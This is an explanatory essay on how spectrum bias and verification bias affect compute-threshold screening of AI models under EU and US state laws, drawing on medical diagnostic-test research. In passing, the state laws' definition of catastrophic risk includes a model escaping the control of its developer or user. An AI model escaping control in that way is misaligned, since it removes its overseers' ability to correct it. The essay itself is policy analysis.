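# Spectrum bias and verification bias in compute-based screening of AI models

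## What is a compute screen, and what would it mean for one to be accurate?

A compute screen is a rule that singles out AI models for further scrutiny when the computation used to train them exceeds a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union and three American states have written such rules into law. Their legislators worry about models that could, for example, carry out a serious cyberattack without human direction or help someone make a biological weapon. Finding out whether a model can do these things takes specialists and a lot of time. Training computation is a single number that a developer can estimate before training begins, so the laws use it to decide which models to examine more closely.

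Doctors do much the same when they use a cheap test to decide which patients go on to an expensive or unpleasant one. Medical researchers have long studied why such tests can seem better or worse than they are. Two of the errors they identified, spectrum bias and verification bias, also apply to compute screens. Both are errors in measuring accuracy, a term that covers several quantities, and the same screen can be excellent on some and poor on others.

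### Training compute and how to estimate it

An AI model consists largely of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers train it by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting the parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, because nearly all of these are floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation). FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. A law-journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would then be the car's speed.

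One way to estimate training compute is to start from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single A100, an NVIDIA chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Multiplying this figure by the number of chips gives the total for a week-long training run. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a careful estimate is lower than this total.

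Someone who does not know the hardware can start from the model instead. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a standard approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. To predict the next token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another 4. Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

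6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That much computation would take 16,000 A100s about twelve weeks at full rated speed. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the correct input to the formula is the number used, not the total.

Researchers and lawmakers disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, the one large run in which a model learns from most of its data. They estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. By contrast, a recital of the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and the American state laws also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The difference was small in the 2024 figures, but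 it grows as developers use more compute in the later stages. An outsider who applies the factor of 6 to a published parameter count and the size of the pre-training data set will miss all of this additional compute, and may put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

### The legal lines in late 2026

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed other parts of the Act in 2026, but not this threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as consolidated on 27 July 2026 and labels amended passages, has no such label on this one.

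Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the line, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model counts as one "with systemic risk" and the developer takes on heavier duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the main ones, which are to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and to assess and mitigate the risks. The developer must also report incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

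These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The threshold may change, because Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes that necessary, and the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page lists it as under review. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments wanted.

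California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (broadly, a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws). Anyone who trains one must publish a short transparency report at release, covering details such as supported languages and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The more demanding duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize the results of its assessments.

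So in California, a model from a small enough developer can cross the compute threshold without anyone having to test what it can do. The bill sets no particular testing standard even for large companies. It requires them to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators shortly before the bill passed. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

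New York and Illinois have copied both of California's numbers, but neither law is in force yet. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The Illinois act became law on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on the same day as New York's. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out its one real novelty, a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer has complied. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit requirement and the duty to publish a framework both begin in 2028.

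Some descriptions of the New York law are out of date because the legislature replaced its substance in 2026. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explained that the 2025 version combined computing power with a measure of financial investment. Levi and colleagues still attribute to New York a requirement of more than $100 million in compute costs and a definition of catastrophe that starts at 100 people. Neither appears in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The amended text defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever it cost, and its definition of catastrophe starts at 50 people, as in California.

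President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also set a federal threshold, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

The invented model from above, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would be subject to the EU's presumption but to none of the three states' rules. Because each threshold is a different test, even though all of them use the same quantity, it makes little sense to ask how accurate "compute thresholds" are in general.

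### Screening in two stages

Under all of these laws, an easy filter comes first, and whatever it picks out then gets a more demanding examination. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as this kind of "initial filter". They grant that evaluations of what a model can do are a better guide to risk. But evaluations require an existing model, while a developer can estimate compute before training, and outsiders such as the companies that rent out the chips can check the figure. They think compute should determine who gets examined, but generally not which safety measures a developer must ultimately take.

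Breast cancer screening has the same shape. A mammogram is quick and fairly cheap, and most women who have one hear nothing more. If the image looks suspicious, further examination follows, in some cases up to a biopsy, in which a pathologist studies a sample of the tissue. Medical researchers have a vocabulary for the parts of this arrangement, and it fits compute screens well:

| Medical term | Meaning | In breast screening | In a compute screen |
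|---|---|---|---|
| Index test | The test whose accuracy is in question | Mammogram | Comparing training compute with the line |
| Target condition | What the test should find | Breast cancer | A dangerous capability |
| Reference standard | The fuller examination taken as showing whether the condition is there | Biopsy | A dangerous-capability evaluation |

A *flagged* model is one above the compute threshold, the counterpart of a positive test result, and an *unflagged* model is one below it. A *dangerous* model is one that has the capability in question, regardless of how much compute went into it. Legal language can blur the difference between flagged and dangerous. When EU law classes a model as having "systemic risk" because of its compute, that is a positive screening result and does not establish that the model is dangerous.

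Measuring accuracy also requires defining the target condition. The three state laws define it fairly specifically, as a material risk that the model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The EU's condition, "high impact capabilities", is less specific. A compute threshold could be a good test for one of these conditions and a bad test for another.

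Compute, like blood pressure, is a continuous quantity, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off will flag at least as many dangerous models as before, but it will also flag more harmless ones. Heim and Koessler describe this dilemma, noting that a low cut-off risks being overinclusive and a high one underinclusive.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose there are 1,000 models in some well-defined population, and suppose (unrealistically) that somebody has given every one of them the full examination. Of the 1,000, 20 are dangerous. The compute screen flags 50, and 15 of those are dangerous. The numbers are invented, but they are enough to fill in the whole table:

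| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Unflagged | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The screen makes 40 mistakes. It flags 35 harmless models, which are false positives, and misses 5 dangerous ones, which are false negatives. Heim and Koessler expect real compute thresholds to produce both kinds of mistake, because some high-compute models may be of little concern and some low-compute models could pose significant risks.

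Two of the usual measures come from reading down the columns, starting from what the models really are:

- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the screen flags: 15 / 20 = 75%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless models that the screen leaves unflagged: 945 / 980 = 96.4%.

Two more come from reading along the rows, starting from the screen's result:

- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged models that are dangerous: 15 / 50 = 30%.
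- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged models that are harmless: 945 / 950 = 99.5%.

Prevalence, the share of all models that are dangerous, is 20 / 1,000 = 2%. It describes the population and not the screen, but it has a strong effect on the predictive values. Writing all the quantities as fractions,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

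The top of the fraction is the share of all models that are both flagged and dangerous, and the bottom is the share that are flagged at all. In the example this gives 0.015 / 0.050, which is 30% again. If 10% of the models were dangerous, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the positive predictive value would rise to about 70%. This rise would come entirely from the larger share of dangerous models, since the screen would be no better at telling them from harmless ones.

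Low prevalence also makes some measures high even for a useless screen. The compute screen has a negative predictive value of 99.5%, but a screen that flagged nothing would score 98%, because 98% of the models are harmless. The share of all models classified correctly is an even worse guide, because it is 96% for the compute screen (15 + 945 out of 1,000) and 98% for the screen that flags nothing. Calling a compute line "accurate" is therefore unclear without naming the measure.

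Which measure matters most depends on what happens after each kind of mistake. After a false positive, somebody has to do an unnecessary evaluation, or in the EU perhaps only write a well-argued letter to the Commission. After a false negative, the model usually gets no further review. There are few exceptions: the Commission can designate an unflagged model if it learns of one, and California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models below its threshold. Low sensitivity is therefore the more serious defect in a first filter, because the second stage can correct false positives but doesn't examine the models the filter missed. California's legislators recognized that a filter could miss dangerous models when they wrote in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

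### Two claims that need different data

People who argue about compute lines tend to claim either that most flagged models are harmless or that the screen misses few dangerous models. Both claims are true or nearly true in the example, where 70% of flagged models are harmless and the screen misses a quarter of the dangerous ones. But the claims are about different cells of the table, so they are not two ways of describing how strict the line is.

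The claim that most flagged models are harmless is about positive predictive value, the share of flagged models that are dangerous. If a screen flags 50 of 1,000 models, an investigator can check the claim by evaluating only those 50. Finding 15 dangerous and 35 harmless would confirm it, regardless of how many of the other 950 are dangerous.

"The screen misses few dangerous models" is a claim about sensitivity, and here the 50 evaluations settle very little. They supply the 15 on top of the fraction. The bottom is 15 plus however many dangerous models are sitting unflagged, and nobody learns that number by looking at flagged ones. The next table keeps the flagged row exactly as it was and changes only the number of dangerous models among the 950:

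| Dangerous but unflagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96.4% | 30% | 100% |
| 5 | 75% | 96.4% | 30% | 99.5% |
| 15 | 50% | 96.4% | 30% | 98.4% |
| 45 | 25% | 96.3% | 30% | 95.3% |

An investigator who has evaluated only the flagged models cannot tell these four worlds apart. In the last one, the screen misses three of every four dangerous models, yet more than 95% of unflagged models are still harmless. Specificity also changes little across the four. As long as dangerous models are rare, almost all of the 950 unflagged models are harmless, so the investigator can estimate specificity reasonably well from the flagged evaluations and the total number of models. Sensitivity varies widely because it depends heavily on how many unflagged models are dangerous, a small number in a large and mostly unexamined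 group. In the original example, only one unflagged model in 190 is dangerous.

It is also possible to estimate a screen's sensitivity without knowing whether most of the models it flags are harmless. If someone obtained a fair sample of dangerous models by a method unrelated to compute, and three quarters of them were above the line, that would be decent evidence for a sensitivity of 75%. But the sample wouldn't show how many harmless models are also above the line, so it couldn't show whether most flagged models are harmless.

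In practice, investigators never have the completed table. They have figures from some group of models, often not the group the law covers, and have examined some of those models far more closely than others. Spectrum bias is the error of applying a test's accuracy in one group to another group where its accuracy differs. Verification bias is the error in an estimate of accuracy that arises when a case's chance of receiving the reference standard depends on its screening result.

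## Why does a test's accuracy depend on who is tested?

A test's sensitivity and specificity can change with the people tested. Doctors who work out a patient's chance of disease often take both figures from a published study and assume that they hold in their own clinic. In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein warned that a study with too narrow a range of sick or healthy people can misrepresent how the test will perform in practice. One of their cases was a blood test for bowel cancer that looked good in patients with advanced disease but did less well in wider use.

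### The carcinoembryonic antigen test

Tumours of the digestive tract can release carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) into the blood. Around 1969, a Montreal group reported finding CEA in 35 of 36 patients with colon or rectal cancer, a sensitivity of 97%. The group found none in healthy people or in patients with diseases of other organs.

Other hospitals could not match this. *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system* (LeBel, Deodhar and Brown, 1972) reported that the Montreal method had detected 65% of colorectal cancers at the Cleveland Clinic. A modified version detected 82% (46 of 56), and another team had detected 72%. Moertel tested 36 patients whose cancer had come back near the original site but had not visibly spread, and only 9 had abnormal levels. *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers*, a much later review, pooled the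 published results and put CEA's sensitivity for colorectal cancer at 53% and its specificity at 86%.

The test did no better in people not suspected of having cancer. In *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975) tested stored blood from 956 elderly residents of Busselton, Western Australia, and checked their health records for the following four years. Of the 44 who tested positive, 6 died of cancers associated with CEA, while 18 of the 912 who tested negative developed such cancers. By that count, the test detected 6 of 24 cases, or 25%. Examining some of the people who had tested positive revealed two more hidden cancers, which would make it 8 of 26. Some of these tumours may not have existed when the blood was taken, so 25% is only a rough guide to sensitivity.

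The usual conclusion is that CEA detects advanced cancer and misses early cancer, and there is good evidence for it. Among 60 patients operated on for rectal cancer, CEA was abnormal in 90% of those whose tumours surgeons could not fully remove, 50% of those whose cancer had reached only the lymph nodes, and 23% of those at the stage before that. But LeBel and colleagues looked for a link between stage and CEA level and found none, though the team that had reached 72% did find one. The hospitals also used different versions of the test and different cut-offs, from 1 nanogram per millilitre in Cleveland to 5 in Busselton, and a higher cut-off lowers sensitivity at any stage. Differences in how the test was done therefore explain some of the fall from 97%.

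False positives depended on the patients too. A doctor who suspects bowel cancer usually has to distinguish it from other bowel diseases with similar symptoms. In Cleveland, the modified test was positive in 28 of 38 patients who had an inflamed bowel and no sign of cancer. The team that had reached 72% got a positive result in only 1 of its 41 colitis patients, and that patient turned out to have cancer. LeBel and colleagues thought the severity of the colitis might explain the difference, since their own patients were extremely ill and needed surgery, while most of the other team's were outpatients.

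### Overall sensitivity is a weighted average

Suppose a disease comes in several forms or stages, and a test has its own sensitivity in each. If subgroup *i* contains *n_i* diseased people and the test detects a share *s_i* of them, it detects *n_i* × *s_i* people in that subgroup. Adding these up and dividing by the total number of diseased people, *N*, gives the overall sensitivity:

overall sensitivity = (n_1 × s_1 + n_2 × s_2 + …) / N = w_1 × s_1 + w_2 × s_2 + …

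where each weight *w_i* = *n_i* / *N* is that subgroup's share of the diseased.

Take an invented test that detects 95% of advanced cancers and 20% of early ones. In a hospital where nine in ten cases are advanced, its sensitivity is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%

In a clinic where only four in ten are advanced, it is

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 50%

The test works the same way in both places. A gap this wide between stages is plausible. *Multi-Cancer Early Detection Tests*, a blog post by jamesstein18, gives sensitivities of about 17% at stage I and 90% at stage IV for a current blood test that looks for many cancers at once.

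With two subgroups, the difference in a test's overall sensitivity between two places equals the difference in their shares of advanced cases times the difference in the test's sensitivity between the subgroups. Here that is 0.5 × 75 points, or 37.5 points. This mechanism has no effect if the test is equally sensitive at every stage or if both places have the same mix of cases.

Broad groupings of cases can also hide large differences in a test's sensitivity. *A novel blood based triage test for colorectal cancer in primary care* cites pooled sensitivities for a common stool test of 79–82% for stage III and IV cancers and 73–80% for stages I and II. For T1 tumours, which have grown only into the shallow layers of the bowel wall, sensitivity is 40%. Most T1 tumours without spread belong to stage I, so the figure for "early" cancer averages them with tumours that the test detects much more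 often.

Specificity is also an average over subgroups, each weighted by its share of the people without the disease. Across both rounds of testing in Cleveland, 54 of 57 healthy people tested negative (95%), but only 10 of 38 patients with inflamed bowels tested negative (26%). A comparison group of only healthy people would therefore give a specificity of 95%. If one in ten had an inflamed bowel, it would be 88%, and if half did, it would be about 60%.

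### Cases near the line

Many diseases have no clear line between stages, or even between present and absent. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 millimoles per litre, but glucose varies continuously and nothing special happens at that level. Hermann Brenner and Olaf Gefeller showed in 1997 that a test's accuracy in such cases depends on how many of the people tested are close to the threshold. Any measurement has some error. A small error will not change the diagnosis of someone whose true glucose is 12, but it can easily change that of someone at 6.9 or 7.1, so most mistakes happen near the threshold.

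The invented figures below are for a test that misclassifies 30% of the people near the line and nobody else:

| True fasting glucose | General population | Diabetes clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 7.0 | 800 | 300 |
| Just below 7.0 | 140 | 200 |
| Just above 7.0 | 50 | 200 |
| Well above 7.0 | 10 | 300 |
| **Prevalence** | **6%** | **50%** |
| **Sensitivity** | **75%** | **88%** |
| **Specificity** | **95.5%** | **88%** |

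Of the 60 people with diabetes in the general population, 10 are clear cases and 50 are borderline. The test detects all of the clear cases and 35 of the borderline ones, so its sensitivity is 45 out of 60, or 75%. In the clinic, the whole distribution is shifted towards diabetes. Clear cases outnumber borderline ones, which raises sensitivity, but a larger share of the patients without diabetes are close to having it, which lowers specificity.

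Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated this with a smooth bell curve. They kept the line at 7 and slid the curve along, which changed the prevalence. Sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30% over the range, in opposite directions. They note that accuracy would stay constant for a perfect test, or for an all-or-nothing disease where everyone is equally likely to be misclassified, but these conditions rarely hold. Even pregnancy doesn't quite meet them, because a pregnancy test would look more accurate at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some of the pregnant women would be in the first days or weeks.

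### Comparing the sickest with the fittest

Researchers developing a new test often start with patients who are certainly ill and volunteers who are certainly well. This is convenient and avoids arguments about who has the disease, but it excludes borderline cases, both ill and well, so sensitivity and specificity both come out too high. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this as well, by drawing the sick and the healthy from two well-separated groups. With 20% of people diseased, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%, compared with 85% and 95% for the single bell curve at the same prevalence.

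A milder version of the problem occurred with a blood test for heart failure, which measures a hormone that the heart releases when it is stretched. In a large study of breathless emergency-department patients, the test's sensitivity was 90% and its specificity 76%. But doctors were already fairly sure of the diagnosis for most of these patients. Among the quarter they were unsure about, for whom a doctor would want a test, its sensitivity was 88% and its specificity only 55%.

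There is little direct evidence on how much this design inflates accuracy. Catalog of Bias' *Spectrum bias* reports a review that compared study designs by their diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among the diseased divided by the same odds among the healthy. Studies that set severe cases against healthy controls had an odds ratio 4.9 times as high as the comparison studies, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so the data are compatible with no inflation. Other studies that recruited the sick and the healthy separately gave results close to those of studies that followed a single group of patients. This suggests that the inflation comes from leaving out the middle of the range rather than from separate recruitment, though the interval is so wide that the arithmetic supports this conclusion better than the data do.

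### How far accuracy moves with prevalence

If prevalence changes but the mix of cases does not, sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If there are twice as many patients with the same range of severity, the test detects twice as many and misses twice as many. In clinics, though, prevalence and the mix of cases tend to change together. A specialist sees more patients with the disease than a family doctor does, and sicker ones.

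To show how much this matters, Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a 2013 reanalysis of 23 meta-analyses, covering 416 studies in all. Each meta-analysis combined at least ten studies of one test. The reanalysis excluded studies that had recruited sick and healthy people separately, because investigators choose the prevalence in such studies. It then used a statistical model to estimate how each test's sensitivity and specificity varied with prevalence across studies.

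Sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence, depending on the test. The association with prevalence was statistically significant for 8 of the 23. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose, while sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. One of the larger shifts was in CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. As the share of patients with a clot rose from 25% to 82%, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and estimated specificity fell from 97% to 58%.

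A 2023 analysis of 6,909 studies found higher sensitivity and lower specificity in studies with higher prevalence, as Brenner and Gefeller's model predicts. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds of detecting a diseased person were 1.47 times those in the lowest quarter, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times those in the lowest quarter. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter would therefore have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity in the highest.

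Neither analysis shows that the mix of patients caused the shifts. A flawed reference standard can also make accuracy vary with prevalence, and doctors reading X-rays seem to change what they count as abnormal when they have just seen a run of abnormal images. Prevalence is best treated as a warning sign, because if it is very different in a doctor's clinic than in the study, the patients probably differ in other ways too.

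### Do likelihood ratios travel better?

Some researchers have hoped to get around the problem with likelihood ratios, which combine sensitivity and specificity:

- positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)
- negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

The positive ratio is how many times more common a positive result is among the diseased than among the healthy. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result.

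Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor with a new test for bacterial infection, which 10% of his patients with coughs and colds have. One study compared hospital patients who had an infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. Those figures give a positive likelihood ratio of about 32, so a positive result raises the odds of infection from 1:9 to about 3.6:1, a probability of 78%. Another study tested the general population and reported 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. Its ratio is 9, which raises the probability to only 50%. Both calculations use the right prevalence for the doctor's patients, but the first study's ratio is wrong for them.

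Goehring and colleagues (2004) found that likelihood ratios often change less between groups than sensitivity and specificity do. This happens when sensitivity and the false-positive rate rise or fall in proportion. Suppose a blood marker runs higher in smokers, whether or not they are ill, and a test for it is positive in 60% of non-smokers with the disease and 6% of those without it. Among smokers, the figures are 90% and 9%. The positive likelihood ratio is 10 in both groups, but the negative ratio is 0.43 in non-smokers and 0.11 in smokers.

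If only the people with the disease differ between two places, the positive likelihood ratio is no more stable than sensitivity, because both change by the same factor. When cases shift relative to a cutoff, the ratio can be much less stable than sensitivity or specificity. In the CT example, it fell from about 25 at the lowest prevalence to 2.4 at the highest, because sensitivity rose by less than half while the false-positive rate rose more than tenfold.

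### Effect or bias?

Ransohoff and Feinstein's paper gave rise to the term "spectrum bias", but Mulherin and Miller objected to the term in 2002. If a test detects advanced cancers more reliably than early ones, they argued, the difference is a property of the test, not an error in the study. They proposed calling this variation a "spectrum effect", which becomes a bias only if someone ignores it. Usher-Smith and colleagues also prefer "effect".

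In the invented example, 87.5% is a good estimate for the hospital, where nine in ten cases are advanced, but a biased one when applied to the clinic, where the true figure is 50%. It can also mislead a doctor at the hospital who uses it for a patient whose cancer, if present, would be early, because the relevant figure for that patient is 20%. Willis (2008), in *Spectrum bias*, makes this point about family doctors, who need to know how a test performs in patients like the one they are seeing but mostly get averages over broad populations.

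Someone who knows a test's sensitivity in each subgroup can adjust for a different mix of patients by changing the subgroups' weights, as the calculation for the clinic did. This only works for subgroups that the original study included. If the hospital had treated no early cancers, its study would have reported a sensitivity of 95%, and reweighting could not have recovered the 20% sensitivity for early cancers.

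## Which models were compute thresholds calibrated on, and does their accuracy carry over to others?

Nobody tested compute thresholds on models already known to be dangerous or harmless before the thresholds became law. The closest equivalent to a study population is the *calibration population*, the models from which people learned that more compute brings more capability and which they used to decide where to set the thresholds. Almost all of these were large general-purpose language models trained up to 2023. The models that might be dangerous in late 2026 are more varied, and several kinds have a different relationship between compute and capability.

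### Where the numbers came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations. No model on the market had used that much compute at the time, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. The order also inspired the high thresholds in later American bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

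Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, think legislators probably chose the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to capture models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the EU threshold was just below the strongest model in the calibration population, whereas the American threshold was above all of them.

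Neither choice drew on observed harm. Doctors could set the glucose level that defines diabetes by looking at the levels at which patients begin to show retinal damage. Legislators had no confirmed dangerous models to study, so they reasoned from compute to general capability and from general capability to danger. Only the first step had much data behind it. The Center for Data Innovation concludes that the legal definitions have no strong technical basis. That is fair criticism of the exact numbers, but there was good evidence that compute matters.

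### What compute predicts in large language models

Most of this evidence concerns *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average it over a large sample. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 10 has a loss of 2.3.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power of compute, provided the model and its data grow together:

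loss ∝ (training compute)^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%, because it multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Later researchers revised the formula, but in their versions loss still falls smoothly as compute grows. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models, made by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which larger training runs clearly reach lower loss.

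Legislators care about what a model can do, which is only indirectly related to loss, and the evidence that compute predicts it is weaker. According to Erben and colleagues, compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks, which is enough to forecast scores on existing benchmarks, but it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This seriously limits compute as a screen, because the dangers in the laws are specific. A model that can run a cyberattack without human direction is dangerous even if its average performance on other tasks is mediocre.

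The wide range of the data also makes compute look like a better measure of capability than it is near a legal threshold. Over a decade, the compute used for leading models grew by eight orders of magnitude, and language models improved enormously. GPT-2, from 2019, used roughly a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and is obviously less capable. Distinguishing models on either side of a legal threshold is harder because they can be much closer in compute, such as one at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and one at 2 × 10^26.

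Current data are not enough to determine how well compute ranks today's leading models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 162. The order of the top two depends on the task, since Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164 on the software engineering version of the index. Relating these scores to compute would require training totals, which developers mostly don't disclose. Erben and colleagues surveyed the reasoning models of early 2025 and found that only DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had shared detailed information about its training methods and compute.

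### Reinforcement learning and computation at use

DeepSeek's openness lets us see that ranking models by compute can put them in the wrong order. The table below uses DeepSeek's reported scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The compute figures for the last three models come from the factor-of-6 approximation.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's line? | Contest score |
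|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.1 × 10^24 | No | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9 × 10^23, without its teacher's | No | 56% |

DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, mainly by adding reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A modest amount of extra compute can have a large effect at this stage because the model is trained to solve problems, whereas in pre-training it is trained to predict text of every kind. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training used about 20% of R1's total compute. They call the improvement disproportionately large but caution that it is a single case, and say that a year earlier they would not have expected so much compute to go into post-training.

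A threshold at 10^25 would be a poor screen for "solves more than half of the contest", since it flags the lowest-scoring model and misses both models that pass. Four hand-picked models are too few to estimate accuracy. Llama is also about half a year older than R1, the contest has only 30 questions, and being good at mathematics is not dangerous. But the example shows that a training stage that was rare among the models used for calibration can outweigh a ninefold difference in compute.

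With reinforcement learning, a model's total also depends heavily on which computation is counted. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took only 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the training step would miss 99.8% of the computation. They recommend counting both, because the games depended on the program's current state and would have been little use for training another program.

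R1 also writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so some of its advantage comes from computation at the time of use. None of the legal lines counts this. Its effect is easiest to see for tasks where success is obvious, such as getting into a computer system. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

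1 − (1 − p)^k

If *p* is 5%, at least one of fifty independent attempts succeeds 92% of the time. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model tends to get stuck in the same place, so the true gain is usually smaller. Still, a model that is harmless on a small budget can be dangerous on a large one, even though its training compute hasn't changed. Budgets are also growing. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general.

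### Small models taught by larger ones

The last model in the table has about 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek made it by *distillation*, in which a small "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Here the student was a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on about 800,000 examples prepared mostly with R1. The distilled model scored 56%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training compute outside estimates place above the EU's threshold, scored 9%. Training the teacher had already used the compute needed to discover how to solve such problems, so the student only had to imitate its outputs. It is legally unsettled whether the teacher's compute should count towards the student's total. New York's original law explicitly covered distilled models, but the amendments of March 2026 removed that clause, as the Center for Data Innovation notes.

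Fine-tuning on well-chosen data can do something similar with very small models. Erben and colleagues describe results on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems on which a model once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. Researchers fine-tuned Microsoft's phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, on synthetic problems, using about 2% of its original training compute. Its score rose from 45% to 68%. A model a tenth of that size reached 63%. Phi-1.5's 150 billion training tokens imply about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP of original training compute, roughly one eight-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

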